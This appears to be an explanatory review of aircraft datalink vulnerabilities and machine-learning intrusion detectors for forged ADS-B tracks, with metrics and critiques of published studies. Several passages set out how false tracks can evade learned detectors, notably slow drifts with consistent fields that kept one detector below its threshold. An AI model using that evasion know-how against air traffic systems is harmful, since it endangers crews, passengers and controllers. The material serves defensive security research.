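# Machine-Learning Intrusion Detection and Prevention for Aircraft Datalinks, and Attacks on the Detectors

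## Aircraft datalinks, how they can be attacked, and what an intrusion detector does

A datalink is a digital radio link that carries data between an aircraft and the ground, or between aircraft. An airliner uses several on one flight to report its position, receive clearances (a controller's permission to fly a given route or level) as text, and exchange operational messages with its airline. A link supports a safety service if the safe separation and guidance of aircraft depend on it. Most of the links now in use were designed without a way for receivers to check who sent a message, and radio equipment that can transmit false messages has since become cheap.

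An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks hostile. A learned detector uses a decision rule fitted to recorded data by machine learning, instead of one written by an expert. Researchers have built learned detectors for false aircraft tracks, false transmitters and forged messages. Attackers can target these detectors by corrupting the training data (poisoning) or by shaping false messages so that a trained detector accepts them (evasion).

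### The links in use today

In Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it, with its identity and speed, to anyone in range. Controllers use the reports to follow traffic, and pilots of suitably equipped aircraft use them to see nearby aircraft. The requirement to carry ADS-B dates from 2020, according to *Cybersecurity for the L-band Digital Aeronautical Communications System (LDACS)* (Mäurer, Gräupl and Schmitt, 2021). ADS-B does not check who is transmitting, where a message came from, or whether it was altered on the way, as *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues, 2025) points out. The broadcasts are also unencrypted, but this is less serious than the lack of authentication because ADS-B is meant to tell everyone nearby where an aircraft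 is.

Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) carries clearances and requests as short text messages between a crew and the air traffic control centre responsible for the flight. It replaces some voice communication on VHF radio, where channels are filling up in busy airspace. A companion application, Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Contract (ADS-C), sends position reports to the centre when agreed events occur. Over land, CPDLC usually travels on VHF Data Link Mode 2 (VDL Mode 2), a link from the 1990s with a data rate of 31.5 kbit/s. Mäurer and colleagues found that its requirements and specifications met none of seven properties from a standard internet security glossary, including confidentiality, integrity and authenticity.

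Under CPDLC, only one ground unit at a time, called the "current data authority", is supposed to give an aircraft instructions. This keeps the handover between honest control centres orderly, but it does not prove that a message came from the unit it names. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the worldwide standards, used to cite the arrangement in a note to its security requirements. ICAO's *Proposed Amendment to Annex 10, Volume III and Volume II* (2024) deletes the note as possibly misleading.

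Text also removes a cue, since a pilot may notice an unfamiliar voice giving instructions, but a forged text message looks like any other. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) made this point and reported a survey in which 30% of respondents had never heard of CPDLC and fewer than 10% knew that it lacks authentication. The figures are ten years old and CPDLC is better known now, but it still lacks authentication.

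The Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS) is older than VDL Mode 2. Airlines rely on it for their own traffic, such as maintenance reports and weather, and in many regions it also carries CPDLC and ADS-C. ACARS has no security by default. An optional add-on, ACARS Message Security, provides encryption and authentication to a good industry standard, but *Analyzing Privacy Breaches in the Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS)* (2017) reported no consistent use of it on VHF or satellite channels. Some airlines and manufacturers used their own schemes instead. One was a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed other letter and can be broken by hand.

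Over oceans and polar regions, out of reach of VHF ground stations, crews rely on satellite links and HF radio. The satellite links carry much the same ACARS and CPDLC messages, so switching to them does not by itself let the receiver verify who sent a message. Because regulations require safety traffic to be strictly isolated from passenger entertainment, passengers have broadband while the crew's satellite link runs at a few kilobits per second. A revision of ICAO's satellite standards, due for final review in June 2026, sets performance requirements for newer and more capable services.

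Datalink security in the United States was still poor in September 2026. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the applications that exchange text with aircraft are open to interception and spoofing because of limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design. It gives the example that an attacker could fraudulently cancel a clearance.

### The links that are supposed to replace them

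A new radio link and a new network that runs over many links should bring cryptography into this traffic.

The new radio link is the L-band Digital Aeronautical Communications System (LDACS), a long-range ground-based system modelled on a mobile phone network. It will carry CPDLC, ADS-C, airline data and digital voice. *L-band Digital Aeronautical Communications System (LDACS)* (Mäurer, Gräupl and Schmitt, 2022) gives its ground-to-air data rate as 315 to 1,428 kbit/s, or 10 to 45 times that of VDL Mode 2. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, published the final version of that document in March 2023. LDACS is designed so that aircraft and ground station authenticate each other and agree on keys, after which the system protects both user messages and its own control messages in transit.

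No airline could rely on LDACS in 2026. An ICAO working group had adopted the draft standards in November 2022, according to *LDACS*, a history kept by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which leads the work. But LDACS transmits in the gaps between the channels of distance-measuring equipment, a navigation aid that aircraft already depend on, and ICAO's navigation and surveillance panels raised comments about compatibility. ICAO's *Global Developments Related to CNSS* (2026) records a decision to postpone submission of the standards until those comments are resolved. The target for the standards to apply is 2028, "assuming things move as planned", according to an ICAO paper on a regional workshop (2026). *Interoperable LDACS Reference Implementation and Demonstration Deployment* (Gräupl, Bellido-Manganell and Jansen, 2026) presents the system at the demonstration stage.

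The Aeronautical Telecommunications Network (ATN) connects aircraft with control centres and airlines across whatever radio links are available. Its original version, ATN/OSI, uses a family of protocols that failed commercially. The newer version, ATN/IPS, uses internet protocols. ICAO adopted the standards for ATN/IPS in March 2025, and they became applicable on 27 November 2025, along with new manuals on security services, cryptographic key management and risk assessment.

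However, adopting a standard does not by itself protect flights. The proposed text required systems that support the security services to be *capable* of authenticating their peers and the source of messages, as a defence against "phantom controllers" and "phantom aircraft". Whether anyone switches the capability on depends on local policy, which the secretary of the responsible panel explained includes the policies of airlines, air navigation providers and communications companies as well as states. According to the same text, ATN/OSI was expected to continue in the air, particularly over VDL Mode 2. When someone at the April 2026 workshop asked about the schedule for the new internet addressing, the answer was that there is no defined timeline. The programme of an October symposium, ICAO's *The Future of International Civil Aviation* (2026), still listed the question of where airlines and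 navigation providers should start.

### What an attacker can do to a link

The table lists six kinds of attack. Ngamboé and colleagues define all of them except replay, which appears in the 2016 survey paper's discussion of CPDLC. The consequences are examples of what could happen if nobody notices the attack in time.

| Attack | What the attacker does | A consequence for a controller or pilot |
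|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Listens to genuine messages | An outsider learns which clearance a crew holds and can word a later forgery to fit |
| Jamming | Disrupts the channel so that genuine messages do not get through | The controller loses the text link and has to handle each aircraft by voice |
| Deletion | Suppresses particular genuine messages | A clearance never reaches the crew, or an aircraft drops off the display |
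| Modification | Changes the content of a genuine message | The controller sees an aircraft at a false altitude and misjudges its separation from another |
| Injection | Sends a message of the attacker's own making | A crew receives a clearance that no controller issued |
| Replay | Records a genuine message and sends it again later | A crew acts on an old clearance after the controller has given that level to someone else |

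Some of these attacks are much easier to notice than others. Jamming is obvious, and deleting ADS-B reports leaves a gap in a track that should update steadily. Ngamboé and colleagues leave both out of their study for that reason, and leave out eavesdropping because it does little direct harm. They concentrate on modification and injection, especially the gradual attack, in which the falsification grows slightly with each message. No single change looks wrong, so the displayed position can drift far from the aircraft's real one before an alarm goes off. Deletion may be harder to spot on CPDLC, because text messages come at irregular intervals and a controller may learn that one is missing only when the crew fails to answer.

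The 2016 paper called it trivial to spoof CPDLC clearances because nothing authenticates them. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory, announced in a bulletin (CISA, 2026), on vulnerabilities in CPDLC over ATN-B1, a set of data services that runs on the older ATN. A related vulnerability record, INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2025-71409* (2026), describes rogue ground stations that inject messages and so produce misleading clearances. NVD's *CVE-2025-71410*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes attacks that end a CPDLC session, which leads to a return to voice and more work for the controller. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-71412* (2026) covers false emergency messages and rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10 and the complexity of the attack as high.

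The vendor is more reassuring. In a statement reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-71412* (2026), it says that the flaws can be exploited in a laboratory but only under very specific conditions, and that exploitation outside a laboratory is unlikely. Both assessments can be right. The protocol has no check on the sender, which was the 2016 paper's point, but an attacker may still find it hard to meet all the other conditions on a live flight. However, the vendor is judging the opportunities attackers have now, and these can change even if the equipment stays the same.

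### Why cryptography leaves work for a detector

The obvious response is to add authentication. *How secure is CPDLC?* (Alhalabi, Alawida and Hasan, 2025), a review of attacks and defences, stresses the need for encryption, hashing and digital signatures. *Security in Digital Aeronautical Communications A Comprehensive Gap Analysis* (Mäurer, Guggemos and colleagues, 2022) concludes that solutions already exist in the scientific literature and that the standards need to adopt them. On this view a detector is a poor substitute, because a valid signature gives very strong evidence about who holds the key, while a detector only judges whether a message looks unusual and will sometimes be wrong.

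This argument for cryptography seems correct, but detection is still needed, mainly because new links take so long to introduce. Governments allocated spectrum to LDACS in 2007, ICAO began to standardise it in December 2016, and the standards may apply in 2028, after which airlines still have to fit the radios. The present type of analogue voice radio has been in service since 1948. Securing the old links in the meantime is also difficult. Mäurer and colleagues observe in their 2021 chapter, using VDL Mode 2 as their example, that security becomes more expensive and less likely the later it is added in a system's life. Participants in ICAO's April 2026 workshop agreed that ACARS and VDL Mode 2 must remain fit for purpose while the new systems are being prepared. ADS-B broadcasts travel outside both LDACS and ATN/IPS, so neither authenticates them.

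Secret keys can also be stolen or misused. Ngamboé and colleagues argue that this can defeat a whole cryptographic scheme, and that the scheme may fail silently because the receiver finds the signature valid and accepts a malicious message. A compromised insider whose job gives access to an aircraft or a ground system may be able to send false data from a device with valid credentials, without stealing a key. A detector that examines the content of messages might detect the false data in either case.

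Even if every key is safe, authentication establishes only who sent a message, not whether its content is true. An ADS-B position comes from satellite navigation. If an attacker spoofs the aircraft's navigation receiver, the aircraft will broadcast the wrong position, and a signature would confirm only that the aircraft sent it. Cryptography also does not help when the channel is jammed.

Detection is useful because it covers attacks that other defenses don't prevent. For the next decade or two, that means nearly all attacks on some links and a smaller share on others. The detector doesn't have to use machine learning. Receivers at several sites can compare a signal's arrival times to locate its source (multilateration), and a Kalman filter can predict an aircraft's next position from the laws of motion. A learned detector is justified only if it improves on what these methods can do. Some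 kind of monitoring is lacking at present. GAO found that the US Federal Aviation Administration had no defined capability to detect all threats to its radio spectrum in real time.

### How a detector decides

A signature detector (unrelated to digital signatures) raises an alarm when traffic matches a pattern from its list of known attacks. Its alarms are easy to explain, and it tends to raise few of them on ordinary traffic, but it misses attacks that are not on the list. An anomaly detector has a description of normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it. It can therefore catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless oddities such as a diversion round a thunderstorm.

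Data can depart from normal in three ways. A point anomaly is a single value that is wrong by itself, such as an airliner reported at ten times its maximum speed. A collective anomaly is a group of values that are each plausible but abnormal in combination. A contextual anomaly is abnormal only in its context, and Ngamboé and colleagues consider this the typical case in ADS-B data. They give the example of an aircraft at 10,000 feet, which may be normal on a domestic flight but not over the mid-Atlantic, where cruising altitudes exceed 30,000 feet. Simple statistical and clustering methods detect point anomalies well but have difficulty with contextual ones, which is the main reason researchers have turned to neural networks that process a sequence of messages.

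Machine-learning detectors also differ in whether their training data are labelled. In supervised learning, each example is labelled "genuine" or "forged", and the program adjusts itself until its answers agree with the labels. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The program might, for instance, learn to predict the next message in ordinary traffic, and later treat a large prediction error as a sign of an anomaly. Unsupervised learning suits aviation in that recordings of ordinary flights are plentiful. Labelled attacks are scarce, so researchers usually make them by altering genuine recordings, and a supervised detector then learns the researchers' idea of an attack. Like a signature list, it may miss attacks that differ from the ones it was given, although it can generalise to similar ones.

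The two can work together. Ngamboé and colleagues first trained a network on unlabelled benign traffic to forecast ADS-B messages. They then trained copies of it on labelled data, each to recognise one type of attack, and combined the copies into a classifier that detects attacks and identifies their type.

An IDS raises an alarm and leaves the decision to a person. An intrusion detection and prevention system (IDPS) also acts, for example by blocking the traffic it has flagged. This is faster and can keep a forged clearance from reaching the cockpit, but it makes false alarms more serious. If an IDS wrongly flags a genuine position report, a controller has to give it some attention, whereas an IDPS that blocks the report may make a real aircraft vanish from the display. Blocking everything suspicious would have the same effect as an attack that deletes genuine messages.

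### Counting a detector's mistakes

Experiments on detectors report their results in a few standard measures, all of which come from four counts. Suppose a test contains 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are forged, and the detector does as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged messages | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
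| Genuine messages | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are forged, here 900 / (900 + 90), or about 90.9%. A controller can use it to judge how much to trust an alarm.

*Recall* is the share of forged messages that the detector flags: 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%. The other 10% get through.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 90.5%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A detector that flagged every message in this test would have 100% recall and 10% precision, so its F1 would be about 18%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%.

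The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine messages that the detector wrongly flags, which in this test is 90 / 9,000, or 1%. It differs from the share of alarms that are false, which in this test is 9.1%.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the detector classifies correctly, is 98.1% in the example. This figure is not very informative, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90%.

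Precision and F1 depend on the mix of messages in the test, whereas recall and the false positive rate do not. In the example, one message in ten is forged. Real attacks are far rarer, so the same detector would have much lower precision in service. Results also depend on whether the experimenter counts messages or flights. At a false positive rate of 1% per message, a genuine flight that sends 1,000 messages would produce about ten false alarms, so a detector with a low error rate per message can still raise an alarm on almost every flight. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, and nobody has shown that this is the right balance between missing a false clearance and raising an unnecessary alarm.

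## Detecting false aircraft tracks in ADS-B broadcasts

An airliner cannot change its altitude, speed or direction arbitrarily, and flights on the same route tend to follow similar paths. Most machine-learning detectors for ADS-B are therefore anomaly detectors trained on recordings of genuine flights. These detectors need only the messages, while checks on the radio signal need measurements that ordinary track data don't include.

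### From a window of messages to an alarm

Chevrot, Vernotte and Legeard (2021), in *DAE*, describe an autoencoder, the most common kind of detector. The program divides each track into one-minute windows of 30 messages. Aircraft broadcast position and velocity about twice a second, but successive messages are nearly identical, so the researchers kept one every two seconds. Five numbers describe each message: altitude, ground speed, vertical rate, distance from the previous position, and the angle between the aircraft's direction of travel and the direct course to its destination. The detector does not use latitude and longitude directly, so one trained on European flights can work in other parts of the world.

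Each window now holds 150 numbers. A neural network called the encoder compresses them into 10, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds 150 numbers from those 10. Training adjusts both networks until they can rebuild windows from genuine flights closely. Ten numbers are too few to describe every possible window, so the networks learn the patterns of ordinary flying and distort windows that don't fit them.

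The next step measures the distortion. With the values rescaled to comparable ranges, the error of a window W is the mean squared difference between what went in and what came out:

e(W) = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a received value, x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt counterpart, and n is the number of values. (The formula printed in the paper has "1 −" in front of the squared difference, which would make the score fall as the error grows. The detector flags high scores, so it needs the version above.)

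Finally, the program compares the error with a threshold τ, calculated from the errors on genuine training flights:

τ = μ + 3σ

where μ is the mean of those errors and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 0.020 and the standard deviation 0.010 (invented numbers). The threshold is then 0.050, and a window with an error of 0.060 raises an alarm. If the errors followed a normal distribution exactly, about 0.13% of genuine windows would exceed the threshold. Chevrot and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.0% across their test data, so either large errors are commoner than the bell curve implies or the test flights differed somewhat from the training flights.

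A forecasting detector instead predicts the next message and measures the error between that prediction and the message that arrives. In *Machine Learning Toolbox for Anomaly Detection in Low-Flying Aircraft Surveillance*, Pirolley, Couturier and colleagues use forecasts of latitude and longitude to detect ghost tracks, which an attacker injects around a real aircraft to confuse its tracking. The more sharply a ghost turned away from the real path, the larger the forecast error became. A gradual attack is harder for this method to detect because the false messages soon become part of the history it uses for its next forecast.

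### From one route to any route

In *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017), Habler and Shabtai were, to their knowledge, the first to apply machine learning to ADS-B security. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained a separate encoder-decoder for each of six routes, such as Tel Aviv to London Luton, on 54 to 80 recorded flights per route. They calculated each message's error as 1 minus the cosine similarity, then added up the errors over a window of 15 messages. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions.

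The detector's threshold was the 95th percentile of its errors on genuine flights. This set the expected false positive rate at about 5%, and the measured rates were between 3.9% and 5.8%. The choice of threshold matters when comparing detectors, because a false positive rate depends partly on it and partly on the detector.

The design was limited because it examined each aircraft separately and needed a history of flights on every route. *VizADS-B* (Akerman, Habler and Shabtai, 2019) addressed the first limitation by drawing all the traffic in a 10,000-square-kilometre area around an airport as a series of images, with an arrow for each aircraft. The arrow's position, direction, length and size showed the aircraft's location, heading, speed and altitude. An encoder-decoder for image sequences then rebuilt the images. The program marked a sequence as suspicious if the rebuilt images differed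 too much from the originals, and raised an alarm when more than five sequences in a longer window were suspicious.

At five European airports, the program detected attacks that added aircraft better than attacks that altered existing ones. Reversing an aircraft's heading was hard to detect, probably because it changes only a small part of the picture. The program could also highlight the area it had rebuilt least accurately. With these highlights, a human expert took about five seconds per frame to tell false alarms from attacks, and had fewer than ten suspicious frames to check an hour. That workload seems manageable, although the test used one expert looking at selected frames, and a controller would also have traffic to separate.

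*Facing airborne attacks on ADS-B data with autoencoders* (Fried and Last, 2021) addresses detectors' dependence on familiar routes. Business jets, training flights and aerial work often have no route history. Fried and Last used differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous message. Altitudes of 30,000, 30,100 and 30,200 feet become two steps of 100 feet, and a climb over Spain looks like a climb over Norway. They measured the result by ROC AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher error than a randomly chosen genuine example (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On flights absent from the training data, their method scored 0.935 to 0.951, against 0.627 for existing methods, which had evidently learned particular routes more than how aircraft fly.

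Two other designs from 2021 changed the autoencoder itself. VAE-SVDD uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a range of plausible descriptions rather than just one. It sets the threshold automatically by fitting a boundary around normal errors. The DAE of Chevrot and colleagues, which later papers call a contextual autoencoder, has one encoder but separate decoders for climb, cruise and descent, each with its own threshold. They trained it on 1,008 flights over 15 European routes and compared it with VAE-SVDD, an LSTM autoencoder of Habler and Shabtai's type, and an isolation forest, a simpler method that scores a data point by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest.

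| Measure and test data | LSTM autoencoder | Isolation forest | VAE-SVDD | DAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, gradual speed drift | 0.886 | 0.937 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| F1, invented crash | 0.005 | 0.925 | 0.573 | 0.955 |
| F1, constant position offset | 0.060 | 0.598 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| F1, diverted Ryanair flight | 0.778 | 0.729 | 0.152 | 0.439 |
| F1, all test data | 0.544 | 0.797 | 0.440 | 0.738 |
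| False positive rate, ordinary flights worldwide | 0.6% | 31.3% | 10.1% | 1.1% |

The isolation forest has the best overall F1, but it flagged nearly a third of ordinary traffic on the worldwide test, which makes it unusable there. The DAE's separate decoders help expose the invented crash. The LSTM autoencoder's single decoder reconstructed the crash with little error because it resembled a normal descent. The DAE treats any aircraft more than 300 km from its departure and arrival airports as cruising, so it sends a mid-route descent to the decoder for level flight, which reconstructs it poorly.

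The constant offset is more worrying. The researchers shifted a flight's reported position by one degree of latitude and one of longitude, about 132 km, and the three neural detectors flagged 3% to 8% of the false windows. The shifted track keeps the real flight's shape, speed and altitude, so these detectors respond only when the offset begins or ends. Differencing has the same weakness, since subtracting successive positions removes any constant shift. An independent position measurement from radar or signal arrival times would reveal the error at once. Learned track detectors are therefore a poor replacement for such measurements where both are available. The case for them is strongest in airspace where ADS-B is the only source, such as over much of the ocean.

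The Ryanair flight is the only real incident in the table. In May 2021 Belarus forced flight 4978, bound for Vilnius, to divert to Minsk. The aircraft broadcast its true position throughout, but the detectors raised alarms because the flight path was unusual. The DAE did so before the crew set the emergency code, about two minutes after the aircraft began to change course. The test counted those early alarms as false positives because it labelled the flight as anomalous only from the emergency code onward.

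Researchers next turned to the transformer, a network that relates every item in a sequence directly to every other item. TTSAD uses one network to predict the next value and a transformer to rebuild the sequence. It has the same kind of automatic threshold as VAE-SVDD. It reached an F1 of 0.94 on speed drift, barely above the contextual autoencoder's 0.939. Ngamboé and colleagues considered scores at this level too low for a safety-critical system.

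### Adding labelled attacks

The detectors described so far learn only from genuine flights. The detector that Ngamboé and colleagues published in October 2025 also learns from labelled attacks, in the second stage of its training. Their recordings came from OpenSky, a network of volunteers' receivers, and summarise each aircraft's state every 10 seconds. They trained the forecasting stage on one dataset and four classifiers on a second, one each for false altitude, false ground speed, false heading and genuine traffic. They then tested the combined detector on a third dataset. The three datasets came from different days and times. The detector's answer is the class whose classifier gives the highest probability.

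In all the labelled attacks, the error grew gradually, by 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of ground speed or 1 degree of heading with each message.

The researchers compared a transformer with an xLSTM, an LSTM extended with a larger memory and finer control over what it keeps. The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the sequence length, while an xLSTM processes the sequence in order. They also tested both models on an attack that was not in the training data, in which an aircraft's reported speed drops to zero and its position freezes for a short time.

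| | xLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, attacks of the kinds used in training | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| False positive rate on the same test | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| F1, unseen "standing still" attack | 0.910 | 0.832 |
| False positive rate on the same test | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Computing time | 7.26 s | 2.1 s |

On the simpler task of separating genuine from falsified traffic, the xLSTM had an F1 of 0.982 and the transformer 0.920. An autoencoder scored 0.891 and a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, 0.889. It is perhaps surprising that the random forest, a method from 2001, did nearly as well as the autoencoder on attacks that supposedly require deep learning.

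The paper's false positive rate for the autoencoder, 0.012, is the lowest of all the methods compared, but it must be wrong because it contradicts the autoencoder's other results. Half the flights in the test were under attack, and the paper reports a precision of 0.890 and a recall of 0.901. Per 1,000 attacked and 1,000 genuine examples, that recall means 901 correct alarms. If these are 89.0% of all alarms, there were about 1,012 alarms, of which 111 were false. The false positive rate is therefore about 0.11, and the reported accuracy of 0.893 gives nearly the same value. The other methods' figures pass this check. With the correction, the xLSTM has the lowest false positive rate, at 0.018, which makes the case for this new method stronger than the paper's text does.

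The xLSTM's advantage is less certain on ground speed. The paper reports an F1 of 0.989 for the xLSTM's classifier and 0.987 for the transformer's, but the transformer's printed precision and recall imply an F1 of about 0.992. One of these numbers is a misprint, so it is impossible to tell which network did better on that attack.

Ngamboé and colleagues compare these two scores with the earlier 0.94 for TTSAD and conclude that their approach performs better. It may, but the scores are not directly comparable. The earlier detectors had never been trained on an attack, and they were tested on other recordings. The new classifiers were trained and tested on the same drift of exactly 1.9 knots per message. The paper reports no test with a smaller step or a downward drift, although an attacker could use either.

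The attacks may also have been easier to detect because each one changes a single field and leaves the others alone. A false climb of 82 feet every 10 seconds amounts to about 490 feet per minute, while the vertical rate in the same messages still indicates level flight. A false ground speed disagrees with the distance between successive positions. Either a classifier or a few lines of ordinary code could reach a high score by detecting these contradictions. A careful attacker would avoid them by changing the related fields together. The study did not compare the networks with a plain consistency check, so it does not show how much of the 0.989 depends on machine learning.

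The result on the unseen attack moderately supports the claim that the networks generalise. The attack is probably easier to detect than an unfamiliar gradual one would be, because the reported position freezes and the speed drops to zero abruptly, which is physically impossible for an airliner in flight. None of the classifier's three attack types describes a frozen aircraft, and the researchers do not explain which answers they counted as correct.

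### Time to detection

A detector that is 99% accurate is of limited use if its alarm comes ten minutes late. Computing time and time to detection both matter, but the literature tends to conflate them. Computing time is how long the program takes to process the messages it has. Time to detection runs from the first false message to the alarm, so it includes the wait until the falsification is large enough, or fills enough of the window, to push the result over the threshold.

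The 7.26 and 2.1 seconds in the table are computing times. Ngamboé and colleagues compare them with the 5 to 12 seconds that a rotating surveillance radar takes between updates, and find that the xLSTM's delay fits within this range but may be too long where controllers need quick decisions. Faster hardware or better-optimised code would shorten the delay. If one classification takes 7.26 seconds and each aircraft sends a new state every 10 seconds, one copy of the program can follow about one aircraft, unless it processes many in parallel, as neural networks usually can.

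Time to detection depends on the window, which for these classifiers is 50 messages long. Take the altitude attack on an aircraft in level flight, with 10 seconds between messages:

| False message | Time since the first one | Altitude error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 s | 82 ft |
| 12th | 1 min 50 s | 984 ft |
| 13th | 2 min | 1,066 ft |
| 25th | 4 min | 2,050 ft |
| 50th | 8 min 10 s | 4,100 ft |

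At the 13th message the error passes 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation between airliners. A window takes more than eight minutes to fill entirely with false messages. By then the display has been wrong by more than 1,000 feet for six minutes, so saving five seconds of computing time makes no practical difference.

The detector may not need a full window of false messages to raise an alarm. In a live system the window slides along the track, so just after an attack begins it holds 49 genuine messages and one false one. The classifier might raise the alarm at the tenth false message or at the fortieth. Ngamboé and colleagues label whole flights as attacked or genuine. They do not describe how they fill a window at the start of an attack, report scores for partly falsified windows, or state how long the attacks last. If the drift ran through a whole flight, the altitude error after an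 hour would be close to 30,000 feet, and windows from that stage would be trivial to classify. The F1 of 0.989 therefore does not measure how soon an alarm would come.

Habler and Shabtai measured the detection delay in messages and found that it varied greatly with the attack. Random noise and a segment spliced in from another route both raised an alarm at the first false message. For a gradual altitude drift of 400 feet per message, the average delay was between 26 and 37 messages, depending on the route and the direction of the drift. That delay implies an altitude error of roughly 10,600 to 15,000 feet at the time of the alarm. The abstract correctly states that the method detected all of the injected attacks, but a controller would probably have noticed the drift well before the detector did. The detector also flagged only 37% to 65% of the windows affected by the drift.

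Reducing false alarms usually delays detection. Habler and Shabtai also tried raising the alarm only after several suspicious windows in a row. Requiring 15 cut the false alarm rate to between 0.05% and 1.3%, and every attack still triggered an alarm, but never before the fifteenth suspicious window. Chevrot and colleagues suggest grading alarms by how far the error exceeds the threshold. In their false positives, the error barely exceeded the threshold, while for the diverted Ryanair flight it reached almost five times the threshold. Grading would help with sudden events, but the early part of a gradual attack would receive the lowest grade.

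Shorter windows are possible. The DAE's covers one minute, and Pirolley and colleagues use about two minutes of flight to classify an aircraft by its movements as an airliner, a light aircraft or a helicopter. They then compare the result with the type registered to the identity the aircraft broadcasts. This could expose a drone that claims to be an ambulance helicopter, the scenario they had in mind for a stadium in Toulouse. However, short windows contain less evidence, and their classifier confused helicopters with light aircraft on long straight stretches, where the two move similarly. For gradual attacks, reporting the size of the falsification when the alarm goes off would be more informative than reporting the F1, because the size shows how wrong a controller's display can become.

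### How researchers make attack data, and what the data leave out

Almost every attack in these studies is synthetic. Other fields of computer security have databases of past attacks, but Cretin, Vernotte and colleagues knew of no publicly reported false-data attack on air traffic control when they wrote *Test Data Generation for False Data Injection Attack Testing* (2020). They describe FDI-T, a tool that turns genuine recordings into attack recordings.

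The user gives the tool a recording and a list of instructions, each with a time interval and the aircraft to target. The tool then alters the messages that match. It can replace a value or add a constant offset, random noise, or a drift that grows with each message. It can also delete some or all of an aircraft's messages, insert a ghost aircraft that transmits every 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, split one aircraft into several diverging copies, or replay an old flight with new timestamps.

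To change a trajectory, the user supplies new waypoints, each with a time of passage, and the program fits a smooth curve through them and the unchanged parts of the flight. It then recalculates speed, direction and vertical rate to match the new positions, which avoids the contradictions between fields that result from drifting a single field. To get the ground speed for a message, for example, it measures the distance between the positions five seconds before and five seconds after the message and divides by ten seconds.

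Cretin and colleagues used the tool against their own copy of Habler and Shabtai's detector. The copy detected four of five standard attacks but missed the deletion of four out of every five messages, possibly because the recordings they used had shorter gaps between messages. They then moved the track of a flight from Oslo to Paris by 100 km over more than half of its length, which altered nearly 5,000 messages. The detector's error stayed far below the threshold throughout. A detector of this type has little to detect when the change is slow and the fields agree with each other. An attacker who also knows how the detector works can design messages to evade it, and should do even better.

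Simulated attacks can contain artefacts. The fitted curves are smoother than real tracks, so a person can see on a plot of the error where the alteration begins. The tool also cannot add messages when it lengthens a path, so the aircraft may have to fly impossibly fast to cover the extra distance. Chevrot and colleagues, who tested with the same tool, acknowledge that such traces could make detection easier. They consider the problem more serious for supervised detectors, which might learn to recognise the tool. A detector trained only on genuine flights cannot learn these artefacts, but they may still improve its test scores.

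The tool edits recordings of messages that receivers have already decoded, so it also leaves out how genuine and false signals would interact. A real aircraft keeps transmitting during an attack, so a ground station may receive two conflicting versions of one flight, or lose messages when the signals collide. Ngamboé and colleagues assume an attacker who suppresses all the genuine messages and leaves only the false ones. This makes detection harder, because it removes the conflict between the two versions, which would be a strong clue, but it also requires a capable attacker. Edited recordings cannot be used to measure how often attackers would manage to suppress every genuine message.

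Replay attacks, by contrast, can be simulated almost perfectly, but tests of realism cannot detect them because the messages come from a real flight. Pirolley and colleagues therefore compare tracks with a database of past flights. They convert each stretch of 32 time steps into a sequence of small left and right turns and look it up in a table. Moving, rotating or rescaling the old track leaves the sequence unchanged, and they handle mirror images separately. They report an accuracy above 96% for all the attacks in their study. Because the method relies on turns, it presumably works least well when an airliner cruises in a straight line.

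A more basic problem with synthetic data arises when the genuine and false messages come from different sources. *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection* (Ahmed et al., 2025) compared three networks designed for tabular data, with each message as a row. Its 180,716 genuine messages came from OpenSky, while its 163,490 malicious messages, covering nine types of attack, were generated in an air traffic simulator called OpenScope. DeepGBM, which passes the output of boosted decision trees to a neural network, identified the type of message with 98.07% accuracy. NODE, built from layers of differentiable decision trees, reached 96.17%, and TabNet, which weights the most relevant columns, reached 92.7%.

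All the genuine rows describe real flights, and all the malicious rows come from the simulator. A network could therefore separate them by any systematic difference between the two sources, such as rounding, typical speeds or the region of the world, without learning anything about attacks. All three networks detected ghost aircraft perfectly, which is what one would expect if they had relied on such differences, but does not prove that they did. A fairer design would take genuine and malicious messages from the same source, as FDI-T does, or include ordinary simulated flights labelled as genuine.

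The differences between attack types are more informative than the headline accuracy, because the malicious messages at least share a source:

| F1 by attack type | DeepGBM | NODE | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost aircraft | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trajectory modification | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Aircraft standing still | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Message delay | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

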